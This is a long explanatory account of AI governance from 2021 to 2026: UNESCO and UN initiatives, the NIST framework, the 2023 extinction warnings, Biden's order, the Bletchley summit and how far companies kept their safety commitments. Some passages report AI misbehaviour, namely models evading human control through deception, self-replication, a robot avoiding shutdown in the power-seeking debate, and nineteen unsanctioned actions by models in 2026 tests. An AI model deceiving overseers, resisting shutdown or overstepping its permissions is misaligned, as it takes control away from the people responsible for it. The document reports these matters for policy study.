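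Some critics think that even a brief mention of long-term risk does harm. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) argues that human survival appeals to powerful decision-makers because it looks like a neutral cause everyone can support, and that it draws attention away from immediate harms and awkward political choices. The point about its appeal fits the British strategy quite well, since taking a distant risk seriously required no sacrifice from ministers. The point about distraction fits less well, because the strategy discusses bias, privacy and fairness at greater length than misalignment. It also promised a standard for disclosing how public bodies use algorithms, which officials published just two months later. In these years, economic growth competed with immediate harms for ministers' attention more than long-term risk did.

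### The UN Secretary-General's agenda

In September 2021, António Guterres published *Our Common Agenda*, a programme for the United Nations after the pandemic. He proposed a Global Digital Compact, an agreement among governments that might include promoting regulation of AI to ensure that it was "aligned with shared global values". He also called for more work to identify "extreme, catastrophic and existential risks", and for the UN to publish a report on global risks every five years.

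Guterres used "aligned" more broadly than a safety researcher would. A surveillance system that does exactly what its owner wants is aligned in the technical sense but could still violate human rights. His language on existential risk is closer to Bostrom's and Ord's, but he applied it to dangers in general, especially pandemics and climate change.

From 2020 the Future of Life Institute, a group known for its warnings about AI, worked with France and Finland as a "champion" of the AI recommendations in the Secretary-General's earlier plan for digital cooperation. Those recommendations were mostly about explaining AI decisions, keeping humans accountable and not letting machines make life-and-death decisions. The institute therefore had a recognised role in the UN's work on AI, but this does not show that it supplied the sentences of 2021.

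A Secretary-General can't bind states, so governments had to negotiate each proposal. They adopted a Global Digital Compact in September 2024, which is also non-binding.

### UNESCO's recommendation and how it follows up

In November 2021 the 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. It was the first global agreement on the subject, but the United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, had no vote because it had left UNESCO at the end of 2018. It rejoined in 2023 and is due to leave again at the end of 2026.

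The recommendation is mainly about ethics. It sets out values and principles, then applies them to eleven policy areas, including data, the environment, gender, education and health. Member states agreed that AI should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance, and that as a rule "life and death decisions should not be ceded to AI systems". They also asked for human oversight and for the prevention of safety risks throughout a system's life. They did not address systems that resist correction by their operators.

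UNESCO's director-general appointed 24 experts in 2020 to write the first draft of its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, and government negotiators revised it the following year. One of the 24, the Chinese computer scientist Zeng Yi, signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk, though he may not have had that concern when he worked on the draft. The text draws much more on human-rights law and the ethical principles of the previous decade than on fears of catastrophe.

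UNESCO recommendations are not legally binding, but UNESCO's constitution requires member states to submit each new one to their competent authorities within a year and to report on what they have done about it. Reports on the AI recommendation are due every four years, and a government faces no penalty if it reports having done nothing.

UNESCO also offers a readiness assessment, designed to turn the recommendation into a list of tasks for a particular country. A national team works through questions about the country's laws, society and culture, research and education, economy, and technical infrastructure. The team checks, for example, whether the data-protection law covers automated decisions, who has internet access, and who is missing from the data. It consults officials, companies and civil society, then publishes a country report with recommendations. Chile was among the first to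 finish, and it revised its national AI policy afterwards.

By 2025, UNESCO counted roughly 70 countries that had started or completed an assessment. That is a lot for a voluntary scheme, and a ministry with three people working on AI may find the help more useful than a treaty. However, the figure only measures participation. It includes countries that are still filling in the questionnaire, and a government that has completed an assessment may not have changed the weak laws it identified. The assessments also examine governments and don't test any company's model.

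### From principles to procedures in the United States

American officials moved from principle to practice differently, through two documents that gave organisations more detailed guidance. The White House science office published the first, the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, in October 2022. It came from the ethics side of the AI debate and set out five principles: systems should be safe and effective, they should not discriminate, they should protect people's data, people should know when a system is being used and why it reached a result, and people should be able to turn to a human instead.

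Alondra Nelson, a sociologist who studies technology and inequality, led the work on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist known for his research on algorithmic fairness, helped write it. The White House had hired people who had warned about biased systems and let them draft the policy. Most of the document is a technical companion that explains what each principle would require. Under the "safe and effective" principle, for example, developers should test a system before deployment and be prepared not to deploy it at all.

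The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights opened with a notice that it was non-binding and was not government policy. Agencies could use it when writing their own rules, and President Biden's 2023 order on AI drew on it. Donald Trump revoked that order in January 2025, on his first day back in office. The Blueprint is still available on the National Archives' copy of the Biden White House website.

The second document, which has lasted better than the first, is a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. Congress had ordered the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, to write it, and NIST published it in January 2023. The framework groups the work under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. For example, a hospital buying software to rank patients by urgency would first decide who is responsible for it and who can switch it off. It would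 then describe where staff will use the software and whom a mistake could hurt, and test how often it is wrong, including for different groups of patients. Finally, it would decide whether to fix the faults, accept them or stop using the software, and repeat the process as conditions change.

One passage in NIST's framework reflects the concerns of safety researchers, who had lobbied for something like it. Where severe harm is occurring or "catastrophic risks are present", NIST advised that "development and deployment should cease in a safe manner" until people can manage the risk. While NIST was consulting on drafts, a group led by Anthony Barrett at Berkeley published detailed guidance on catastrophic risks, written for the framework. The safety researchers' campaign may well have helped, though other respondents also wanted attention to severe harms. The passage is remarkable for a standards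 agency, but companies are free to ignore it, and each organisation decides for itself how much risk is too much.

NIST added a companion guide for generative AI in 2024, which covers risks including help with making chemical or biological weapons. The Trump administration kept the framework, but in its AI Action Plan of July 2025 it told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change.

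A voluntary framework can also gain legal force when a legislature refers to it. A 2025 Texas AI statute gives a company a defence if it discovers its own violation through an internal review while substantially following NIST's generative AI guide or a similar framework. The company still doesn't have to use the guide, but its lawyers now have a reason to recommend it. None of the UNESCO principles gives American firms a similar legal benefit.

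### What a sentence in a strategy can do

Official mentions of alignment gave sympathetic officials something to cite when they asked for money. A programme officer proposing a safety research scheme no longer had to start by explaining why a federal agency should care. In 2020 the three safety groups asked the US government to expand research funding through the National Science Foundation. By 2023 the foundation was running a $20 million programme on safe learning systems, partly paid for by Open Philanthropy, a private funder that had long supported work on AI risk.

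They could also help to justify appointments. Matheny moved from the commission to the White House in March 2021, within weeks of its final report, and took senior posts on technology and national security. The three groups had asked for National Security Council staff to coordinate AI policy, and the new administration now had someone there who had thought about catastrophic risk for years. His career would probably have qualified him for these posts without the report.

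Britain's strategy gave civil servants a standing reason to work on long-term risk before most ministers were interested. That mattered when ministers suddenly became interested in 2023 because, as Kingdon observed, there is rarely time to start from nothing once an issue gets attention.

Ministers' declaration that they took non-aligned AI seriously did not require developers to test their models' alignment or tell the government that the models existed. The next day, DeepMind could have begun training a model of any size in London without doing either.

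## 2023: extinction warnings, the Biden order and the Bletchley summit

In 2023 several political leaders publicly repeated the warning that AI might cause human extinction. Britain set up the first state institute for testing advanced models, the United States ordered companies to report on their largest models, and 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration on the risks. Of these measures, only the American reporting rule legally bound any company, and it lasted less than fifteen months.

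### From ChatGPT to the extinction statement

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Ritchie and colleagues recount that it had 100 million monthly users by early 2023 and had grown faster than any earlier app. Ministers and voters who had never read a paper on AI could now watch a machine write essays and computer code.

The first big warning of the year was the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March. It called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories didn't agree quickly. More than 31,000 people eventually signed, including Stuart Russell, Elon Musk and the Canadian deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, whose research institute, Mila, publicised his support in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of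 signatories in open letter* (2023).

The institute's 2015 letter had asked only for research. This time the signatories also wanted legal measures: dedicated AI regulators, tracking of the most capable systems and of large pools of computing power, watermarks, audits, and liability for harm. The leading laboratories did not pause, but some politicians took up the argument. In a House of Commons debate, the Conservative MP Damian Collins cited the letter and said that companies should have to show that their systems are safe.

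In May Geoffrey Hinton, whose research had helped start the deep-learning boom, left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. On 30 May he signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, which put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. David Krueger, then at Cambridge, had suggested a single sentence because more people could agree to it than to a long letter. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed, as did more than 100 AI professors.

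The signatories did not say how AI might cause extinction, how likely it was, or what anyone should do about it, so a government could cite their one-sentence statement in support of almost any policy.

### How Britain changed course

On 29 March, a week after the date on the pause letter, British ministers published a white paper on AI regulation that kept their 2022 plan to rely on existing regulators. The law firm Goodwin's *Overview of the UK Government's AI White Paper* (2023) describes the aim as a framework that is proportionate, trustworthy, adaptable and clear. Ministers wrote that it would be "premature to take specific regulatory action" on large language models, because rules might stifle innovation and slow adoption.

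Tech Monitor reported that critics, including the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body, thought the white paper had too little on general-purpose AI. Lord Clement-Jones, who had chaired the 2018 Lords committee, predicted "toothless exhortation" by regulators and no regulation of AI development where no regulator existed. The government also announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce to build national capability and encourage wide adoption of safe and reliable models.

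Two months later the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to their joint statement, the UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), they discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". Ritchie and colleagues, relying on later press reports, write that the executives argued for a British-led summit, but the joint statement mentions only possible ways to collaborate internationally.

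In June Sunak announced a summit on AI safety and put Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, in charge of the taskforce. Hogarth had signed the pause letter and had written about the race to build general AI: "We are not powerless to slow down". The UK Government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce* made safety research a key focus for the months before the summit. Hogarth agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies building foundation models, and AI companies promised the taskforce early or priority access to their models.

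Sunak went furthest in a speech at the Royal Society on 26 October. The Spectator Australia's *Sunak sounds the alarm on AI* (2023) reported that he spoke of humanity losing control of a superintelligence, which could lead to extinction. LBC's *Rishi Sunak warns AI safety should be world priority alongside pandemics* reported that he also compared the danger with pandemics and war, close to the wording of the May statement. He then announced that Britain would establish an AI Safety Institute, which grew out of the taskforce.

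| | March and April 2023 | November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Official view of the largest models | Too early for specific rules | A possible source of catastrophic harm |
| Purpose of the taskforce | National capability and adoption | Testing advanced models, as the AI Safety Institute |
| Who tests models for severe risks | The companies | The companies, and the institute by agreement with them |
| New legal duties on developers | None | None |

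In 2023, Sunak borrowed the statement's wording, met three of its signatories, appointed a signatory of the pause letter, and gave the danger as his reason for acting. This evidence links the warnings to the subject of Britain's summit and to the taskforce's change of purpose, but not to a law, because ministers didn't propose one.

Prestige was among the other motives. Sunak said he wanted Britain to be "the geographical home of global AI safety regulation", and ministers had been looking for a leading role in technology since the country left the European Union. The Lords committee had suggested a London summit on AI ethics as early as 2018. But prestige alone does not explain why the government chose safety as the subject, because it could have sought prestige with a summit on AI in medicine.

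Ministers' wish for growth explains what they left out. Productivity and business investment were weak, and Sunak hoped technology would help. In the transcript *UK Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's speech on AI*, he says "we should not rely on them marking their own homework", referring to the companies, and soon afterwards says that Britain's answer is "not to rush to regulate". He also asks how officials could write sensible laws for something they didn't yet fully understand. That is a fair concern, but it applies less to a law that would only require companies to hand over information.

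The influence of lobbying is harder to judge. Three executives met the prime minister, he held the summit they had reportedly suggested, and the new institute could test their models only with their consent. That outcome would have suited a company that wanted to look responsible while giving up little. However, the public record doesn't show what the executives asked for in private, and academics with no product to sell were asking for much stricter measures. The best explanation is that the warnings led the government to take up the subject in those months, and its wish for growth kept it from going further than testing.

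Peter Kyle, the opposition Labour Party's technology spokesman, called Sunak an "inaction man" who had warned the public of dangers to their way of life and then declined to act. In February 2024 ministers conceded that every country would eventually want mandatory rules for the most capable general-purpose systems, but still proposed none.

### The statement at the UN and in Brussels

Thirteen days after the extinction statement was released, UN Secretary-General António Guterres mentioned it in his introduction to a press briefing and told reporters that "We must take those warnings seriously" (Guterres, 2023, *Secretary-General's opening remarks at press briefing on Policy Brief on Information Integrity*). The rest of his remarks were about lies and hatred online, and he proposed a voluntary code of conduct to address that problem rather than the risk of extinction.

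In July Britain convened the Security Council's first debate on AI. In *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*, Guterres (2023) cited the developers' warnings of "catastrophic and existential risks" and welcomed calls for a new UN body to help govern AI. He named the International Atomic Energy Agency and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change among the possible models, and announced an advisory board as a first step. The warnings and the proposal are much more closely connected here, although the advisory board has no binding powers.

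Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the statement in her State of the Union speech that September and called for a global panel on AI like the one on climate, ANSA (2023) reported. The statement was clearly one of her reasons for wanting the panel. It can't explain why the Commission wanted an AI Act, because the Commission had proposed the act two years earlier.

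### The proposal to regulate frontier models

Britain's March plan covered the use of AI models but not their development. In July 2023 Markus Anderljung and colleagues proposed an alternative, which they called frontier AI regulation. It would apply to highly capable general-purpose models that could have abilities dangerous enough to severely threaten public safety, for example by helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

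They gave three reasons ordinary product rules might fail. Dangerous abilities can emerge unexpectedly, so a developer may not know what a model can do. Once a model is in use, nobody can reliably prevent people from misusing it. Copies can also spread quickly if the model is stolen or its developer publishes it, and no one can then recall them.

Their remedy also had three parts. Experts would write safety standards, such as requirements to assess a model's risks before release, let outsiders check the assessment, and monitor the model afterwards. Developers would have to register and report, so that officials knew which models existed. A regulator would enforce the standards, possibly through licences.

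The proposal appealed to governments because a rule for the most capable models would affect few companies. Ritchie and colleagues, who include Anderljung, explain that the computation used for those models was growing about fourfold a year. Only a handful of developers could keep up. Critics replied that licences would concentrate power in the same few companies, and that the proposal focused on speculative dangers. Others doubted that a definition based on computation would last, since better algorithms let developers get the same abilities with less computation.

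The companies and the British government quickly adopted the term "frontier". OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft founded an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, and Hogarth's group became the Frontier AI Taskforce. Neither Britain nor the United States adopted licensing, but the United States introduced a reporting requirement in October.

### Biden's order of 30 October

President Biden obtained voluntary safety pledges from leading AI companies in July. *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) then imposed some legal duties under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence, including the power to demand information. A company that wilfully refuses such a demand risks a fine of up to $10,000, and an individual may face a year in prison.

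Biden gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, "dual-use foundation models". These were large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. He gave three examples of such threats: making it much easier for non-experts to build weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control "through means of deception or obfuscation".

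That definition is too vague for a company to know whether it applies, so Biden added numerical thresholds for the department to use until it wrote its own:

- For most models, the threshold was 10<sup>26</sup> operations of training computation, more than anyone had used by then.
- For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, it was 10<sup>23</sup>, a thousand times lower.
- For groups of linked computers in one data centre, it was a theoretical capacity of 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second. At that speed, a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations takes about twelve days.

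Owners of such computer clusters had to report their location and computing power. Developers of the models had to describe their current and planned training, and how they protected it from attackers. They had to report who held each model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and how securely. They also had to hand over the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately look for dangerous behaviour. Until official guidance on testing was ready, this meant results on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real events and self-replication.

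The rule met all four tests of a binding requirement, with a named addressee, a precise duty, a department to receive the reports and a penalty. But the duty was narrow. At first, companies had to report only the tests they had chosen to run, so a company that had never tested whether its model could help with biological weapons would have had no such results to report. A company with alarming results could report them and still release the model.

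Using a separate law on economic emergencies, Biden also told the department to propose rules for American cloud-computing firms. The firms would have to report foreign customers who used their machines to train large models that might help with cyberattacks.

Parts of the order resemble what safety researchers had asked for. The pause letter called on governments to track both capable AI systems and large pools of computing power, and Biden required reports on both. The order also mentioned deception and self-replication, which had long worried safety researchers. But Biden didn't cite the letter or mention extinction. His statement of purpose named fraud, discrimination, lost jobs and weakened competition alongside national security, and he cited the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights as work to build on. The warnings probably influenced the reporting rule, but they are a poor explanation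 for much of the rest of the order.

The Mercatus Center, a research institute at George Mason University, pointed out that Biden had used a Cold War defence law in an order driven by concern about wider harms to society. This objection is weaker for the order's reporting rule, because weapons and cyberattacks are matters of defence.

The larger weakness was that the rule depended on an executive order. Such an order tells federal agencies how to use powers that Congress has already given the president, and the next president can withdraw it without asking Congress. Donald Trump did so on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. A finished regulation would have taken longer to repeal, because an agency normally has to publish its plan and take comments first. The Commerce Department had proposed one in September 2024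 but had not completed it.

### What governments agreed at Bletchley

The summit was held on 1 and 2 November at Bletchley Park, where British codebreakers had worked in the Second World War. Some Conservative politicians objected to inviting China. Sunak's team thought an agreement would mean far less without China, which attended and signed it.

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023) recognises a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. It attributes the danger to deliberate misuse and to unintended problems of control "relating to alignment with human intent", with particular concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology. The declaration doesn't use the word "extinction", but by signing it the United States and China jointly acknowledged the problem that the White House had set aside in 2016 as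 too distant to affect policy.

The declaration is much weaker on action. Governments "resolve" to cooperate, support a network of scientific research and keep talking. Their most definite plan is to meet again in 2024. They "encourage" developers to be open about how they measure and reduce dangerous capabilities. The phrases "as appropriate" and "where appropriate" occur five times, once in the promise to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on the risks. Nobody checks whether a signatory has done any of this, and there is no penalty for failing to do it.

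Some participants wanted more, including von der Leyen (2023), who called in *Remarks of President von der Leyen at the Bletchley Park AI Safety* for binding rules and authorities with powers to intervene. She also wanted developers to routinely report every significant incident, and cited aviation, where investigators publish what went wrong so that others can learn.

The summit also produced an arrangement for governments and companies to work together on testing models, and a plan for a regular scientific report on the risks. Bengio became the report's chair.

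The first two AI safety institutes were created in the same few weeks. Britain's was the older, since it took over the taskforce's staff, funding and contacts with the companies. It was to test advanced systems so that sudden progress would not surprise the country. The United States announced its own institute at the summit (Privacy Laws & Business, *UK, US, China and EU commit to cooperate on AI*, 2023) and placed it within NIST.

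Neither institute could require companies to submit models for testing or block their release. The British institute still gained a reputation for competence, partly because it hired from leading laboratories and had far more money than its American counterpart. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which was free to refuse the institute's tests, said he would once have expected a government testing body to go badly wrong, but that this one worked as fast as a start-up.

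### Whether the warnings misdirected policy

Many critics thought governments were worrying about the wrong thing. Timnit Gebru, a researcher known for her work on biased AI systems, asked why anyone should trust warnings from people who had invested billions in the technology. Others wanted governments to focus on misinformation, privacy and discrimination. Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit* carried the same complaint about Sunak's October speech.

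Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, break this objection into claims that can be checked: that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate the debate, and turns public discussion and legislation towards the future. They accept that investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but think the simpler explanation is that ChatGPT caused both the investment and the worry. One of them works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, so they are not neutral, but their point about ChatGPT is persuasive.

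The complaint that extinction warnings displaced action on present harms doesn't fit American policy well. Biden's order had separate guiding principles for civil rights, workers, consumers and privacy, and told agencies to enforce existing consumer protection law when companies use AI. The complaint fits British policy better, since the summit, the institute and the £100 million all focused on advanced models, while people harmed by biased systems got no new legal protection. But ministers had chosen in 2022 to rely on existing regulators, and confirmed that choice in March 2023, before the extinction statement was published. The warnings probably took up ministers' time, but it is harder to name a law they displaced.

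*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares a text by people who fear extinction, one by an enthusiast for faster progress and one by critics of present harms. It concludes that all three groups treat AI's course as more fixed than it is and so narrow the choices open to governments. One text per group is weak evidence about a whole movement, and Biden's order shows that officials can draw on two of these outlooks at once.

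Marc Andreessen, a technology investor who opposes most AI regulation, suspected the companies of wanting rules. In 2023 he wrote that some chief executives would profit from regulation that created a "cartel of government-blessed AI vendors", protected from start-ups and free open-source models (quoted in Fisher and Severini, *Making AI Inevitable*, 2025). A licensing system might do that, but the policies of 2023 did not, because a start-up far below Biden's threshold had nothing to report and Britain placed no duty on anyone. If the large companies gained, they did so by looking responsible while nobody could compel them to hand over a model. That supports suspicion of their influence, but it points to too little regulation, the opposite of Andreessen's worry.

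A stronger complaint is that politicians presented a divided profession as united. Fisher and Severini criticise Guterres for this in particular. Experts disagreed about whether human-level AI would be a threat or a benefit, and about whether it would transform society at all. Fisher and Severini argue that technical knowledge can't settle the second question because the answer depends on beliefs about how technology develops over long periods. Hinton himself has attributed his pessimism partly to being "mildly depressed". The engineer Lionel Tarassenko warned in the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts respond to PM Rishi Sunak speech* (2023) that extrapolation often does no better than chance.

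AI's progress since then has made it harder to argue that the technology will change little, but it hasn't settled how likely a catastrophe is. Disagreement about that risk is a good reason to test models and commission a scientific report, as governments did at Bletchley. Von der Leyen admitted there that she did not know how soon machines would be able to reason. The choice of Bengio to lead the report is open to question, since he had signed both of that year's warnings. His signing of the pause letter is the stronger objection, because the letter called on governments to halt training if the companies would not.

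In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) challenges the argument behind the fear of losing control of AI. The argument, familiar from Bostrom's book, is that AI systems with very different goals will tend to seek power, perhaps to the point of permanently disempowering humanity.

Thorstad agrees that power is useful but denies that catastrophe follows. Money would help him with many of his goals, he writes, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An agent that wants some power may also not want control of the world. He accepts that training can produce wrong goals, but he thinks nobody has shown that these errors will be large enough for the argument to hold. He finds this especially doubtful for language models, which understand instructions far better than the simple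 systems in the usual examples.

Thorstad also disputes a theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. It applies to cases such as a robot that can either switch itself off permanently or enter a room from which it can reach several different outcomes. If each outcome has a value and the values are shuffled, the best outcome lies in the room in most shuffles, so most possible goals give the robot a reason to avoid being off. Thorstad replies that training doesn't assign goals at random. He points out that he could commit many crimes against an old lady crossing the street, but their number doesn't make him likely to commit one.

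His other reply is an engineering trick that replaces the robot's off state with a large closed network of harmless states, where the robot can only count sheep. By the theorem's logic, most robots would enter this network and stay there. So either the danger is easy to fix, or counting possible goals is a bad way to predict behaviour.

These are strong objections to the claim that catastrophe is the default result. They don't show that catastrophe is improbable, and Thorstad concludes only that the leading arguments fail to establish the danger. His evidence from language models is weaker, because a model's answers in conversation don't reliably show what it does when it acts on its own. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused. In the UK institute's 2026 tests, models took nineteen unsanctioned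 actions, which suggests that capable models do sometimes overstep, though that is far from disempowering humanity.

Thorstad lists Sunak's summit among the signs of official concern that need a stronger argument behind them. Yet the governments at Bletchley were most concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and two of Biden's three examples of a dangerous model involve people using it to do harm. Someone who completely rejects the power-seeking argument could still support rules against misuse, because in those cases the bad intentions come from a person. The strength of the argument needed also depends on the burden a measure imposes. A moratorium on training would need the strong argument that Thorstad asks for, while requiring a company to share the results of tests it has already run needs much less.

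## 2023 to 2026: what AI companies promised governments and what they did

In July 2023, three months before Biden's order, seven AI companies made promises to the White House. Sixteen companies made more demanding promises at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. No law enforces either set, and the companies have kept them unevenly. The clearest cases of a company holding back its own work for safety reasons came in 2026, under standards the company had written itself.

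### The White House commitments

The first signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight commitments:

1. Have staff and outside experts red-team major new models. The tests should cover biological, chemical and radiological weapons, cyberattacks, control of physical systems, self-replication and bias.
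2. Share information about dangers with other companies and governments.
3. Protect the weights of unreleased models from hackers and disloyal employees.
4. Reward outsiders who find and report flaws.
5. Help people tell whether audio or images come from AI, for example with watermarks.
6. Publish reports on what each significant new model can do, where it fails and how it did in safety tests.
7. Do research on risks to society, including discrimination and loss of privacy.
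8. Build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

With both self-replication and bias on the list, the safety and ethics camps could each find something of theirs in it.

Promises that mentioned particular models applied only to models more powerful overall than any already released, including GPT-4. They therefore covered no product then on sale, and a company that stayed slightly behind the leader could argue that they would never cover its models. For companies that signed in September, the White House changed the test to models more powerful than their own best model.

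The commitments had no deadlines, no one was assigned to check compliance, and companies faced no penalty for ignoring them. They would last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, and the White House called them "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations". In its fact sheet, which the policy archive AGORA reproduces in *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, the White House promised an executive order and bipartisan legislation. Biden issued the order in October, but his term ended without the legislation.

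### The Seoul commitments

The British and South Korean governments announced the second set of commitments on 21 May 2024. Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI signed, along with Naver and Samsung of South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu of China. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) added four names in February 2025, bringing the total to twenty.

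Each company promised to publish a safety framework, a document explaining how it tests its models for severe risks and what it will do if a model reaches set levels of danger. The company would define the thresholds at which a risk becomes intolerable and explain how it would keep risks below them. If it couldn't keep them below the thresholds, it would not develop or deploy the model. That last promise goes well beyond anything in the White House list.

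| | White House, July 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 7 at first, later 16 | 16 at first, later 20 |
| Main promise | Test new models, protect them and report on them | Publish a framework, and hold back a model whose risks exceed its thresholds |
| Deadline | None | The Paris summit of February 2025, for the framework |
| Who decides what is safe enough | Left open | Each company, with outside advice where appropriate |
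| Who checks | Nobody | Nobody, though companies promised to be open about what they do |
| Penalty | None | None |

Each company sets its own thresholds and can move them. Governments had recent reason to doubt such promises. Four developers had agreed around the Bletchley summit to let governments test models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not given Britain's institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. When Computer Weekly asked the British technology ministry whether voluntary promises were enough and when it would push for mandatory ones, the ministry replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

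### How a safety framework works

OpenAI calls its framework the Preparedness Framework. The company's handling of GPT-6 Astra, a model it released in September 2026, shows how the procedure works.

1. *Name a dangerous capability.* The April 2025 version of the framework tracks three: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI's own improvement.
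2. *Set a level.* There are two, High and Critical. For cyberattacks, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains, a Critical model can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step.
3. *Test for it.* On 7 August OpenAI concluded from early evidence that Astra might be Critical. It ran more evaluations, and on 1 September it confirmed the rating, the first it had given at that level.
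4. *Apply safeguards or hold back.* Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a High model stays unreleased until safeguards "sufficiently" reduce the risk. A Critical model needs safeguards during development too. OpenAI therefore moved work on Astra into more isolated computing environments, monitored all use of the model with tools, and left many tasks paused until they met the new standard.

According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company released Astra on 3 September, two days after confirming the rating, with stronger protections against harmful cyber activity. This did not break the framework, because a dangerous capability doesn't rule out release if the company thinks its safeguards are good enough.

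Everyone who makes that judgement answers to OpenAI. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees them. "Sufficiently" has no numerical threshold, so two careful people could look at the same test results and disagree about whether the company had kept its promise.

### How well the companies kept their promises

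The most thorough check on the White House commitments is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* by Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025). They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether the company had a programme for detecting insider threats. Two of the researchers separately scored all 16 companies on every indicator, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on about three-quarters of the 480 scores and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

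The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with 13.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Watermarks and provenance | 92% |
| Public reporting | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 55% |
| Information sharing | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
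| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 23% |

(The study's abstract gives 17 percent for weight security. The gap comes down to Palantir, which gets full marks in the table of scores and zero in the text. Weight security is the weakest area either way.)

The companies scored lowest on securing model weights, the result that matters most for catastrophic risk, because a thief who has a model's weights can remove its safeguards. The watermarking score overstates the companies' performance, since those that didn't generate audio or images got the points automatically. The eight that did still averaged 84 percent.

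Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the American safety institute test their models. They were also the only two whose red-teaming covered every risk on the White House list. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps them promote those models.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that OpenAI and others had founded in 2023, averaged 74 percent, compared with 41 percent for the other companies. The forum explains at most part of the difference, because its members are the biggest developers and some promises made little sense for the others. Palantir and Salesforce, for instance, signed a promise to protect unreleased frontier models, although building such models was not their main business.

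A company can also score low because it hasn't disclosed what it does. The companies promised public reports under only one of the eight commitments, and a company has good reason not to describe how it guards its model weights. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this. Their scores can also be too generous. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety groups, although its encrypted messaging makes abuse harder to detect. Wang and colleagues scored the companies only once, so they can't tell whether the promises changed how any company behaved.

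Some companies have published more favourable accounts of their own. Meta counted publishing information about its models as information sharing, while Wang and colleagues wanted evidence that companies had shared information that was not already public. Salesforce cited its rewards for finding security flaws but did not say whether they covered its AI systems. In 2024, MIT Technology Review asked the first seven signatories what they had done. The six replies showed progress on red-teaming and watermarks and much less on information sharing. Anthropic keeps a web page that matches each of its promises to its actions, a practice that Wang and colleagues recommend to other companies.

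The Seoul promise is easier to check, because anyone can see whether a company has published a framework. METR, which tests models and compares these documents, counted twelve companies with published frameworks in 2025, all of them among the twenty signatories. The other eight had missed the deadline, and no other promise had one. The value of a published framework also depends on whether the company follows it.

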